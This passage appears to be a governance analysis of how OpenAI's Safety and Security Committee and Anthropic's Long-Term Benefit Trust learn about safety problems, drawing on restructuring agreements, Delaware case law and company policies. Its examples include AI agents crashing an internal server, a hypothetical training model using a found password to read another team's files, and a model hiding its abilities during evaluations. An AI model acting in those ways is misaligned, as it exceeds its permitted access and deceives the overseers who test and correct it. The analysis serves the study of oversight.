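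Those contracts are not public. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September and found three important documents still unpublished:

- the written consent of September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers
- the contract that gives the committee its approval right
- the Support and Services Agreement, under which the company supplies staff and resources

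The memorandum quotes part of one sentence from the written consent. It describes the two contracts as future agreements, so the signed versions may contain details or exceptions that aren't in the memorandum. It names no document that gives the chair the right to observe board meetings. That right could be in OpenAI Group's bylaws, a contract or only a board policy.

Paragraph 25 excludes any understanding that is not in the memorandum, which makes the gaps harder to fill. For example, California could not easily argue that everyone had assumed the committee's chair would hear about serious accidents.

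Paragraphs 7, 8, 9 and 11 of the Delaware statement correspond to paragraphs 9, 10, 11 and 13 of California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release only summarizes the Delaware paragraphs, so differences between the release's wording and California's may not exist in the Delaware statement itself.

### What the committee must know to approve something

Paragraph 9 covers the committee's oversight role and approval right, and paragraph 11 covers its power to require mitigation measures or halt a release. Neither paragraph mentions information.

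The committee's right to approve releases implies some right to information. The company must tell the committee about a planned release to get it approved, and the committee can withhold approval until it sees the test results. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee's requests for more data had sometimes delayed a model, according to Not For Private Gain.

How much the committee learns this way depends on whether the company needs the committee's approval for a release or may go ahead unless the committee objects. If the company needs approval, a missing test report holds up the release. Under the other rule, a missing report makes an objection less likely.

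"Approval" suggests that the company needs the committee's consent. But paragraph 9 also requires the right to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, described a weaker role for the committee. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommended safeguards. The company's leadership approved or rejected the recommendations, and the committee oversaw those decisions. OpenAI Group could therefore argue that the contract only had to preserve the committee's power to intervene.

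The committee's practice may have gone further than the policy required. In his testimony, Kolter mentioned a "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee routinely considered them before release. The 2024 written consent might settle this. The Delaware press release does not mention an approval right, although it calls the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety and security. Not For Private Gain attributes the contractual right to both states' agreements.

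Even a committee whose approval is required depends on the information the company gives it. Managers might condense 400 pages of testing into a two-page summary. A deliberately misleading summary would probably breach the contract, but an honest one could omit a result that the managers thought minor. The committee could demand the full 400 pages if it had some reason to think the omitted material mattered.

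### What counts as a safety or security action

The approval right covers only OpenAI Group's actions "relating to safety and security," which the memorandum also leaves undefined. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) finds a partial definition in paragraph 8, the mission-only rule, which includes all the actions and decisions of the committee's members in that role. On this reading, the committee can make something a safety issue by taking it up, but only if it has heard about it.

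Paragraph 9 ties the approval right to the committee's oversight of model development and deployment. The right clearly covers the release of a new model and, on an ordinary reading, also covers a decision to resume tests after a model has misbehaved. Not For Private Gain recounts that AI agents crashed one of OpenAI's internal servers in July 2026. The company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. If resuming the evaluations required the committee's approval, someone had to tell the committee about the crash.

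OpenAI Group could reasonably reply that its engineers restart tests all the time, and that a handful of part-time directors cannot approve each restart. The memorandum also refers to "processes and practices," which fits approval of the company's rules better than approval of every decision made under them. On that reading, the committee would approve a procedure for handling escaped agents and learn what the company planned to do after an escape, but would not necessarily learn that one had happened.

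OpenAI's recent publications suggest that safety decisions arise before release as well as at release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers safeguards during research and internal use as well as after release. If developers need a safety document to continue a training run, continuing it looks very much like an action relating to safety.

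The committee's power to halt is less clear during training. Paragraph 11 refers to halting "the release of models or AI systems," and a model still in training has not reached release. The committee could probably pause a training run anyway, because it can require "mitigation measures" of any kind, "up to and including" halting a release, and a pause is no more drastic than that. But OpenAI Group could read the clause as giving the committee power only over releases.

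Contracts and budgets are harder still. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A contract would seem to need approval if it changed the safeguards on a model, but not if it only set a price. Cutting the team that monitors agents would affect safety practices, but a finance department might treat the cut as ordinary budgeting and not think to send it to the committee.

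### The chair's place at board meetings

Paragraph 10 gives Kolter, the committee's chair, "full observation rights" at all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He can therefore hear what directors ask managers about a launch, which he could not learn from the papers alone. The paragraph does not make clear whether he may ask questions.

The company must also send him all of the board's regular papers, but one-off papers only if they relate to AI safety and security.

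Suppose the board gets a special paper on a sales contract that obliges the company to deliver a new model by March. The paper is not part of the regular package and looks commercial, so the company could leave Kolter off the distribution list, even though the deadline limits the time for testing the model. He would still hear about the contract if the directors discussed it at a meeting he attended.

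Companies often reserve the right to send observers out of the room, for instance when directors take legal advice. Paragraph 10 contains no such exception, though the unnamed underlying document might.

The right belongs only to the committee's chair. The paragraph does not cover whether Kolter may share what he learns, but the right would have little point if he could not use the information in the committee's work.

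Christiano's position is less certain than Kolter's. The memorandum required a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, but gave that person no right to observe OpenAI Group's meetings. OpenAI promised on its website that this director could observe them, and the OpenAI Foundation confirmed it when Christiano joined. Neither statement mentions board papers. Christiano may well receive the same papers as Kolter, but no published legal text requires it.

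### An incident that never reaches the board

Suppose a model in training finds a password and uses it to read files on another team's server. An engineer notices on Tuesday, changes the password and tells the head of research, who considers it a minor bug and restarts the run on Thursday. OpenAI Group's board meets three weeks later, and the incident is not on the agenda or in the board papers.

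Paragraph 10 does not help Kolter here, because he can attend the meeting and read every page the directors receive without finding out about the password. The company has not breached paragraph 10 either, because the paragraph does not require managers to tell the board anything.

The result could change if more people knew. The table applies the wording of paragraph 10 to several possibilities.

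| Who has heard about the incident | Must the company tell Kolter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer and the head of research | No | Nobody has shared it with the board |
| Altman, in his work as chief executive | Probably not | Altman is a director, but heard of it as a manager |
| Taylor, in a private call as chair of the board | Unclear | One director is not obviously "the PBC Board" |
| The board's audit and risk committee, at a meeting | Kolter may attend, but might not get the papers | The right to attend covers committees, while the right to information mentions only the board |
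| The full board | Yes | The incident relates to AI safety and security |

The Delaware wording might help Kolter with the private call. In the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, he receives safety information shared with "PBC directors," whereas California's text has "the PBC Board." A call to Taylor is easier to describe as sharing information with a director than with the board.

This difference is probably just drafting style. Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware's version of the mission-only rule, which also has "PBC directors" where California's has "the PBC Board" and is otherwise almost identical. There is no sign that the officials meant to give Kolter a right to private conversations. Even the wider reading would not cover an incident known only to the engineer and the head of research.

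The committee might learn of the incident through its approval right, but only if Thursday's restart needed approval. Otherwise it would have to depend on someone volunteering the information. Employees can write to the committee, as former employees have done. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is an October 2026 letter to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had just fired.

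### The Support and Services Agreement

Paragraph 13 comes closest to a general request right. It requires a contract under which OpenAI Group provides services and resources that the Foundation "reasonably requires" to support its mission. Examples include advanced research, intellectual property, AI models, technical tools and the company's employees. The Foundation pays nothing, and the company cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

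The list does not mention records or information. Test results would probably count as research, and the Foundation could borrow the engineer who changed the password and ask what happened. It could also ask for the model and have its own expert test it. A request for an email in which two executives discussed whether to tell the board would be harder to justify, because an email is not naturally a "service" or a "resource." But the examples are not exhaustive, and if the Foundation can have the company's employees work for it, it can presumably ask them to find documents.

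If the two sides disagree, the Foundation's board decides which services and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. This term is unusually strong, because a party to a contract does not normally settle a dispute over how much the other party owes it. But the Foundation must still act reasonably, and most of the directors who would decide also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

The Delaware summary lists much the same resources but leaves out the Foundation's power to decide disputes, the absence of payment and the reasonableness requirement. The full statement may include them.

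### Whether the agreement covers oversight

OpenAI Group could try to limit all this to the Foundation's charitable work. The paragraph promises "operational and programmatic support," and charities use words like "programmatic" for their grant programs. The Delaware Department of Justice also listed access to OpenAI's technology under the aim of treating the nonprofit fairly in the transaction, and listed the nonprofit's control of the company as a separate aim. On this reading, the Foundation could borrow engineers to build a tool for disease research, but not to examine the company's safety tests.

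Some of OpenAI's leaders may think of the Foundation in this way. At the Musk v. Altman trial in May 2026, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Not For Private Gain reports that Taylor replied that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." But Taylor was answering a question about staffing, not interpreting paragraph 13.

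The text favors a wider reading of paragraph 13, which refers to the Foundation's "Mission," a term the memorandum takes from the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. According to the Delaware summary, that mission includes developing artificial general intelligence safely, and grants are only one way to pursue it. Under the memorandum, the Foundation also keeps "control and oversight" of OpenAI Group, and it would be strange if it could borrow staff for every part of its mission except oversight. Not For Private Gain reads the agreement the same way and treats a lack of oversight staff as a possible breach.

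The power to decide disputes also helps the Foundation here. Its board determines what it needs "to adequately support" the mission, and it could hardly do so without deciding whether overseeing the company counts as support. OpenAI Group might argue that the board may decide only how much help it needs, and that a court must decide what "Mission" means. That argument would be weak unless the signed agreement defines the word more narrowly than the memorandum does.

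### Protecting the value of intellectual property

The only express limit in paragraph 13 is that arrangements for access to advanced research and intellectual property must "preserve the value" of that property, whether the Foundation or the company owns it.

The concern is that a careless email from a Foundation director could expose a training method, which is worth a great deal while rivals do not know it. The company could also lose legal protection for the method, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

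The limit governs how the company gives access, but does not by itself allow the company to refuse it. If the committee wanted to know whether a new training method makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, OpenAI Group could require committee members to sign a confidentiality agreement and read the research on a company computer that blocks copying, but could not withhold the research just because it is valuable.

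The harder disputes would be over arrangements that technically give access but make it useless. For example, OpenAI Group might offer a one-page summary and claim that anything longer would endanger its secrets. The Foundation's board could decide that the committee needs the full research, and paragraph 13 clearly gives the board the final say on what is needed. It is unclear whether the board also has the final say on security conditions, and OpenAI Group would have some basis for insisting on its own.

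The limit does not apply to everything on the list, since it mentions research and intellectual property but not employees or ordinary product access. An interview with the engineer about the stolen password would reveal little of commercial value, so the company would have trouble using the limit to delay the interview.

### Compared with a general right to request information

The request right that Morley and colleagues describe for Anthropic's trustees is broader than any in the California memorandum, because the trustees do not have to argue that an email is a resource or that a sales contract relates to safety. Kolter's right to regular board papers also covers commercial subjects, but only those that managers put before the board.

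The Foundation's position looks better on exceptions. Apart from general tests of reasonableness, the only limit in paragraph 13 is the one for intellectual property. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's right to withhold customers' confidential information. This advantage may be smaller in practice, since the unpublished Support and Services Agreement could easily contain an exception for customers' data.

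The Foundation is in a much stronger position than Anthropic's trustees in a dispute. If Anthropic calls a request unreasonable, the trustees have no published way to overrule it except by going to court or changing the directors. The Foundation's board can decide for itself what it reasonably needs, and the committee can refuse to approve a release until it is satisfied. Kolter's right as an observer is an exception, because the memorandum gives him no procedure of his own if he doesn't receive a paper.

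Neither body is well placed to discover an incident that managers have kept to themselves. A trustee could request the engineer's report on the stolen password even though it never reached a board, and the Foundation could probably get it under the Support and Services Agreement. But both would first need to know to ask. Only the approval right can reveal information that nobody suspects, and only when the company has to ask permission for something.

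The Foundation could reduce this problem with the powers it already has. It could make a standing request under the Support and Services Agreement for the company's incident log, updated weekly. The committee could go further and require, as a mitigation measure, that OpenAI Group report every escape or unauthorized access within a day. Anthropic's trustees could also try a standing request, though Anthropic would initially decide whether it was reasonable. Managers would still decide what to enter in the log, but leaving out the stolen password would then break a rule, which it does not under paragraph 10.

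## Directors as a source of information for the body that appoints them

A director elected by the Trust could hear about a failed safety test at a board meeting and phone Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, that evening. The Trust would then learn of the failure without making a sworn demand or arguing over what is "reasonably appropriate." Whether the director may make that call depends on Delaware cases about investors and the directors they appoint, none of which involved a body like the Trust.

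### What a director can see

A director's right to information is "essentially unfettered," as Vice Chancellor Laster (2013) wrote in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, quoting earlier Court of Chancery rulings. Each director is entitled to whatever the other directors receive, including legal advice to the board, because they share responsibility for the company. A director who has to vote on a release clearly has the kind of purpose section 220(d) requires for inspecting test logs. One who wanted the logs only because the trustees had asked for them would have a weaker claim.

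### When a director may pass it on

Delaware judges have accepted that a director may share confidential information with a stockholder if the director also owes duties to the stockholder, or if the stockholder put the director on the board as its representative.

Franz-Josef Kortüm ran Webasto AG, a German company, and sat on the board of an American sunroof maker that Webasto owned equally with a subsidiary of Magna, so he owed duties to both companies. In 1998 the sunroof maker earned $2.1 million instead of the $21 million in its budget, and Kortüm later demanded its records. Magna, which managed the business day to day, would let him see them only if he promised not to show them to Webasto.

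Vice Chancellor Jacobs rejected that condition in 2000 in *Franz-Josef Kortum and Webasto AG Fahrzeugtechnik v. Webasto Sunroofs Inc* (FindLaw). He reasoned that Kortüm's duty to Webasto required him to tell it what he found, unless his two sets of duties conflicted. Jacobs barred Kortüm only from sharing the information with Hollandia, a Webasto business that competed with the sunroof maker.

The second reason applies even if the director has no job with the stockholder. Laster wrote in the Kalisman case that a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as its director "when it is understood that the director acts as the stockholder's representative." He didn't have to apply this rule, because the director had promised not to give privileged documents to his investment firm. The National Law Review's *Must Designated Business and Corporate Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013)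 found Laster's statement hard to reconcile with an earlier ruling by Chancellor Allen.

Laster applied it ten years later. Two investment funds had appointed Ira Weiss to the board of FairXchange when Coinbase offered to buy the company. Weiss wanted to hire a banker and look at alternatives. The funds later asked for the legal advice the company had received while Weiss was a director, and the company claimed privilege. Laster ruled for the funds. Reed Smith's *Inside the circle of confidentiality* quotes his explanation that there is an "implicit expectation" that an investor's director can share information with the investor.

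The Delaware Court of Chancery clarified the limits in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (2024). Funds belonging to the investor Carl Icahn held less than 2% of Illumina, a life sciences company, and won a board seat for an employee of another Icahn business. The new director gave the funds confidential board communications, which they used in a complaint against other directors. The court struck the passages that drew on those communications.

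The funds' stake was so small that they had needed other stockholders' votes to elect him. Mondaq's *Circle of Confidentiality* adds that he neither controlled the funds nor owed them fiduciary duties, and that he had agreed to a code of conduct that barred sharing confidential information with third parties.

### Whether the cases fit the Trust

The Trust elects its directors with its own share, without anyone else's votes, so it is better placed than Icahn's funds to get information from them. *Blockholder Director Hazards* (Miller 2015) reads the Kalisman ruling as giving board-level information to any stockholder with a right to appoint a director. On that reading, the Trust is entitled to such information.

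It is less clear that Reed Hastings and the other directors appointed by the Trust are its representatives. FairXchange's investors had a director to look after the money they had at stake, whereas Anthropic could argue that the Trust's job is to choose good directors, who then work for the company. Weil's *Representing a Portfolio Company* points out that even a director appointed by one stockholder owes duties to the corporation and all its stockholders. None of the directors the Trust appointed is a trustee, so they probably can't use Kortüm's argument from a double duty either.

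The Trust's claim is weaker in one respect, because the implicit expectation Laster described concerns investors and the Trust has invested nothing. Jacobs also thought that a private company with two equal owners often has no interests apart from theirs, but Anthropic obviously has interests apart from those of the holder of one share.

But money is also a common reason for restricting what directors may learn or share. Laster cited a case in which a director's pay depended on the price that a stockholder got for its shares, and the court found that he had sought information for an improper purpose. The one restriction Jacobs placed on Kortüm protected the company from a competitor. The trustees have no Anthropic shares to sell, and the Trust runs no competing business. The Trust's purpose mirrors Anthropic's.

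A Delaware court would probably let the Trust's directors share what the trustees need to judge the board, but the question is open. A director who got the answer wrong could be sued for breach of duty. A cautious director would ask Anthropic's lawyers before calling Shah, and the trustees would again depend on the company's permission.

Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by adding a written sentence that names the trustees as permitted recipients of information from directors. Laster recognized that an advance agreement can narrow a director's access to privileged material, and the Illumina ruling shows how much a code of conduct can matter. If Anthropic's code bars disclosure to third parties and makes no exception for the Trust, its directors will be in a position closer to that of Icahn's.

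### Legal advice and excluded directors

Suppose Anthropic's lawyers write the board a memo about the company's liability after an agent copies a law firm's files. If the trustees count as part of the same client, as FairXchange's investors did, Anthropic cannot use privilege to keep the memo from them. If they don't, a director who forwards it might waive the privilege, and the law firm could then demand the memo in a lawsuit against Anthropic. Describing the incident to the trustees would be safer, because privilege protects the legal advice but not the underlying facts.

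A board can also withhold legal advice from a director, either by openly forming a special committee with its own lawyers or after the director and the company have become adversaries. Jason Kalisman's colleagues on the board of Morgans, a hotel company, did both, but only after hiding a deal from him. The company's lawyer told him that no transaction was under consideration. Days later, the day before the board voted, he received eleven documents totaling 385 pages. The judge, Laster, let the company withhold advice only from the day of the vote onward, because the directors had acted in secret until then.

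The same could happen to the Trust's directors while their fourth seat is empty. With the chief executive's tie-breaking vote, the other three directors could form a committee that excludes the Trust's directors, have it investigate an incident, and withhold its legal advice from them. The Trust could prevent this by filling the vacancy first.

Even when the trustees receive information properly, there are limits on how they can use it. Mondaq's *Icahn Stockholders Not Entitled to Privileged Info* says that a stockholder entitled to a director's information still has no unrestricted right to disclose or use it. The trustees could presumably rely on a board paper when deciding whether to reelect a director, but they could not give it to a newspaper.

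### After the shares are listed

Once the public can trade Anthropic's stock, federal securities law also applies to what directors tell the trustees. For example, a director might tell them that a failed safety test will delay the next model by three months. Investors would probably consider that important, so anyone who knew it and sold shares before the company announced the delay could be liable for insider trading, as could a trustee who tipped off a friend to sell.

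These rules allow Monday's conversation but forbid trading on it or helping others to trade. A trustee might own shares in a chipmaker or cloud company whose price the same news would affect. The trustees would therefore need trading restrictions like those that already apply to directors of listed companies.

Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, restricts some conversations. It applies when a listed company, or a director or senior officer acting for it, gives important unpublished information to certain people in the market, including brokers, investment advisers, funds, and stockholders who can be expected to trade on it. The company must publish the information at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, or promptly afterward if it was not.

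Regulation FD probably does not cover disclosures to the trustees, because although the Trust is a stockholder, nobody would expect it to trade its one share. Even if the rule covers them, it exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust or confidence and to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. The first exemption may not apply, because the trustees' main duties are to the Trust, but a short confidentiality agreement would satisfy the second. Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably insist on that agreement, but Regulation FD would not be a reasonable ground for withholding all information from the trustees.

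A stock market listing could cause more trouble for the Foundation, which owns a large block of ordinary OpenAI Group stock and may want to sell some to pay for grants. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. If the Foundation's directors had just learned of an undisclosed safety incident through their seats on OpenAI Group's board, the Foundation might have to postpone a sale.

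### OpenAI's shared boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so most of the Foundation's board knows whatever the company's board learns. OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way partly "to avoid fragmented governance."

The nine directors are in much the same position as Kortüm, because they owe duties to both organizations. His case suggests that they should tell Kolter and Christiano what they learn at OpenAI Group, unless their duties conflict. If Taylor heard about an incident in a private call, he would then probably have to tell Kolter, even if the company did not.

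Kortüm's case involved two businesses, and a court might treat a charity and its subsidiary differently. The argument for letting directors share information with the body that appoints them still looks stronger at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because the Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's whole board and the mission-only rule means the directors' duties to the two organizations should rarely conflict on safety and security.

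The shared directors lack distance from their own decisions. Suppose OpenAI Group's board approves a launch after a rushed review, and the model then helps someone attack a hospital's computers. The Foundation's board must then decide whether to remove the directors who approved the launch, and nine of its eleven members would be judging themselves. They would know what the Group's board had been told, but they would have a strong reason to remember the warnings as vague.

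The mission-only rule doesn't solve this, since people defend their past judgments even when no money is involved. It also doesn't apply to purely commercial decisions, where the two organizations' interests can differ more. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, reports that Adam D'Angelo held equity in Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it.

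The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) deals with dual roles mainly through training. Anyone on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group must take a yearly course on the duties they owe to each, taught by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Having the company's own compliance officer train the people who oversee it is a little awkward. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. Having one would probably help the board more than a course.

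The Safety and Security Committee is better protected, because Kolter and Christiano don't sit on the company's board. But the power to remove OpenAI Group's directors belongs to the Foundation's full board, where they have two of the eleven votes.

### The second Foundation-only director

The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who sat only on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment to that role on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline.

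That clearly satisfies the Delaware terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, they require at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to have no seat on the company's board. California's wording is less clear, because it calls for at least one "current" Foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant someone on the board when OpenAI signed in October 2025, Christiano would not count. OpenAI wrote on its own page that a second Foundation director would "transition" to the role, which slightly supports that reading because it suggests that someone would give up a seat on the company's board.

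The more natural reading is that the term was meant to have another independent director in place within the year, and Christiano's appointment does that. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement, though it gives OpenAI little credit for it. OpenAI therefore appears to have met the deadline under both agreements.

The effect on the overlap between the two boards was small. When the restructuring closed, seven of the eight Foundation directors were also on the company's board. Now nine of eleven are, because Vélez and Vince joined both boards.

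Christiano may add more independence than one would expect from the numbers. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he knows the subject and some of the people. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advises the US government's AI testing center, but has recused himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so the Foundation shouldn't expect him to bring it the government's findings about OpenAI's models.

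### Evidence from Danish foundations

Foundations own many large companies in northern Europe, so researchers can compare ways of overseeing them. Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, did so in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). They studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008.

Their measure, "managerial distance," combines several structural features that separate a foundation's board from the management of its company. They expected distance to help because a board that doesn't run the business can look at it as an owner would, without defending its own management. Companies whose foundations kept more distance did perform better economically, and the association was statistically significant and held up under different tests.

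On this measure OpenAI's structure would score low and Anthropic's high, but the study does not establish that the Trust will do the better job. It found a correlation, and well-run foundations may be more likely to set up separate boards. It also measured economic performance, which could improve at an AI company while its safety testing got worse.

Applying the Danish result to information raises a further problem, because AI safety has no equivalent of audited accounts. A foundation's board can stay well away from a brewery and still learn from its accounts each year whether it made money. Distance does little harm when outsiders can measure the result, but a great deal when the only people who know about a failure work at the company. So although the Danish evidence is a good reason to worry about OpenAI's shared boards, it is only weak reassurance about how little Anthropic's trustees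 may hear.

### Shared boards or separate ones

Sharing directors helps less with information than it seems to. The Foundation learns everything that OpenAI Group's board knows, but not about incidents the board hasn't heard of. Once a problem does reach the board, one or two shared directors could report it to the rest of the Foundation. The other seven add little information and take away most of the Foundation's independence.

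Anthropic has roughly the right separation between directors, who sit on the board, and trustees, who do not but can replace the directors. Its weakness is that the directors may not know whether they are allowed to talk to the trustees. A confidentiality agreement and clear permission to share information would remove much of this uncertainty without putting any trustee on Anthropic's board.

OpenAI would have to give up more. For the Foundation's board to be a real check on the company's board, a majority of its directors would need to serve only on the Foundation's board, each with Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings and receive the papers. With eleven directors, that means six, four more than it has now.

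## What the two bodies have been told in practice

Trustees and committee members probably learn most of what they know from routine reports and briefings, without invoking a legal right. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for this reporting. Much less is public about what they have reported.

### How a finding should reach Anthropic's trustees

The main rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. The version that took effect on July 8 requires a risk report every three to six months.

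If a tester found that a model hid its abilities during evaluations, Anthropic's own experts would assess the finding and describe it in the next report. Colleagues, and usually some outsiders, would look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would then approve the report and decide whether to go ahead with the model. They don't have to send the report to the board and the Trust until they have done both, but must then send it "promptly."

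The trustees therefore normally hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. The executives must also send them the internal feedback on the report, so the trustees should at least see what the staff thought. If an engineer objected in writing that the tests were too easy, the trustees could read the objection even though the executives had overruled it. The list of documents the trustees must receive does not include comments from outside experts.

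The order is different when Anthropic relies heavily on the "marginal risk" argument that its model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same threat. In that case the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto over a model. But the policy is voluntary, and the board can change it after consulting the Trust. The executives would presumably also be the first to judge whether the argument played a "major role," and they could avoid a vote by basing their argument on the model's safeguards instead.

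Anthropic does not write a risk report for every release. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis. If a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognizing this. Anthropic must also send its risk reports to the trustees, but that duty does not explicitly cover the separate analyses, so a trustee might first read one on the company's website.

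Briefings should fill some of the gaps. Anthropic must "regularly" brief the Trust on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. Anthropic made this a formal requirement only on April 29, 2026, so any earlier briefings were presumably voluntary. The policy sets no interval, so a quarterly call would seem to satisfy it.

The system for reporting violations of the policy does not include the trustees. Staff can report a suspected violation, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work for that officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, and prompt notice if one proves correct and involves a material safety risk, but the Trust is entitled to neither. Anthropic also describes an internal emergency alert system and an internal forum for general concerns. To learn of a violation, a trustee would have to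 ask the company or hear from a director, who might not be sure they were allowed to share it.

### How a finding should reach OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's committee should hear about a major release before it happens. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also receive regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after release, and have regular contact with the safety and security teams. The promise predates the restructuring by a year, but the committee is probably still normally informed this way, since the California memorandum called for an approval right consistent with existing practice.

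Contact with the safety teams could be the most useful part, because an engineer who ran the tests is more likely to mention a result that nobody could explain than the leaders who brief the committee, who usually want to release the model.

A finding normally goes to the Safety Advisory Group before it reaches the committee. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group recommends safeguards to the company's leadership. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not changed the framework since April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least yearly. The framework still did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version.

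OpenAI adopted a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with California and European law. California can fine OpenAI for breaking this one. But according to Not For Private Gain, it largely covers models that the company releases to outsiders, and it doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibility for judging risks and safeguards as the first policy does. A dangerous result from a model that OpenAI never plans to sell could fall mostly outside the framework.

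It is also disputed whether OpenAI still has the team that produced evidence about catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July. OpenAI denies this.

OpenAI gave a newer account of the process on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the document, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the committee oversees them.

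On paper, this extends the committee's oversight to the two stages before release. It matters most for the second stage, when a model can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and the staff's Slack messages. But "oversees" could mean anything from approving each move to reading a summary a month later. The Japanese report mentions no document that staff must send to the committee at any stage.

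OpenAI's rules on accidents mainly cover what it tells the public. When a safeguard fails, OpenAI investigates even if nobody was harmed, and discloses the incident publicly where it considers that possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. 日本時事新聞 describes no matching duty to tell the committee, so under the rules as described, the committee could first hear about an escape on OpenAI's blog.

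### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence that either body receives information in time to use it is Kolter's testimony on May 12, 2026 in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. Kolter recalled two occasions when the committee had "formally requested a delay of models." He said that "many other times" it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He also said that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

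Kolter had a reason to describe the committee as active, but he was under oath, and OpenAI's staff could easily have contradicted a false claim about delays. His account suggests that managers often sent safety evidence the committee found incomplete, and that the committee read it closely enough to notice what was missing.

Kolter did not identify the models or describe the concerns, at least in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, so outsiders cannot tell whether a delay prevented anything serious. The testimony also concerns release, when the company has the strongest reason to come to the committee, so it reveals little about what the committee hears during training and internal tests.

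### The public reports

No Anthropic trustee seems to have given a comparable account. The closest is the Trust's commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Anthropic organized its public-benefit reporting around five aims, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safe development a universal practice backed by law.

The more specific the trustees' commentary is, the better evidence it is of what they have been told. They could praise or criticize Anthropic's published work without having seen anything private. If they listed their briefings, with dates, and any requests Anthropic refused, outsiders could check whether the company was following its own policy.

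OpenAI Group must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain found none in September 2026, but the company still had a few weeks until the first anniversary of its October 28 restructuring. It is not clear whether OpenAI has published one since.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report how it had told the committee about safety incidents and how the committee responded. It also asked for figures on the staff and money the committee had received, so that the public could track them from year to year. OpenAI could decline these requests, because the restructuring agreements require the report to demonstrate progress toward the mission, and the company could do that with chapters on medicine and education.

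### The 2023 dispute over Altman's candor

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, gave examples in a podcast interview the following May. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman, who was reinstated within days of the firing, said he strongly disagreed with her recollection. A law firm that reviewed the firing for the new board concluded in March 2024 that it followed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The ChatGPT example shows how hard it is to write a good reporting rule. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview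 and did not expect it to become so popular, so managers required to brief directors on "major" releases might have left it out in good faith.

### The Hugging Face incident

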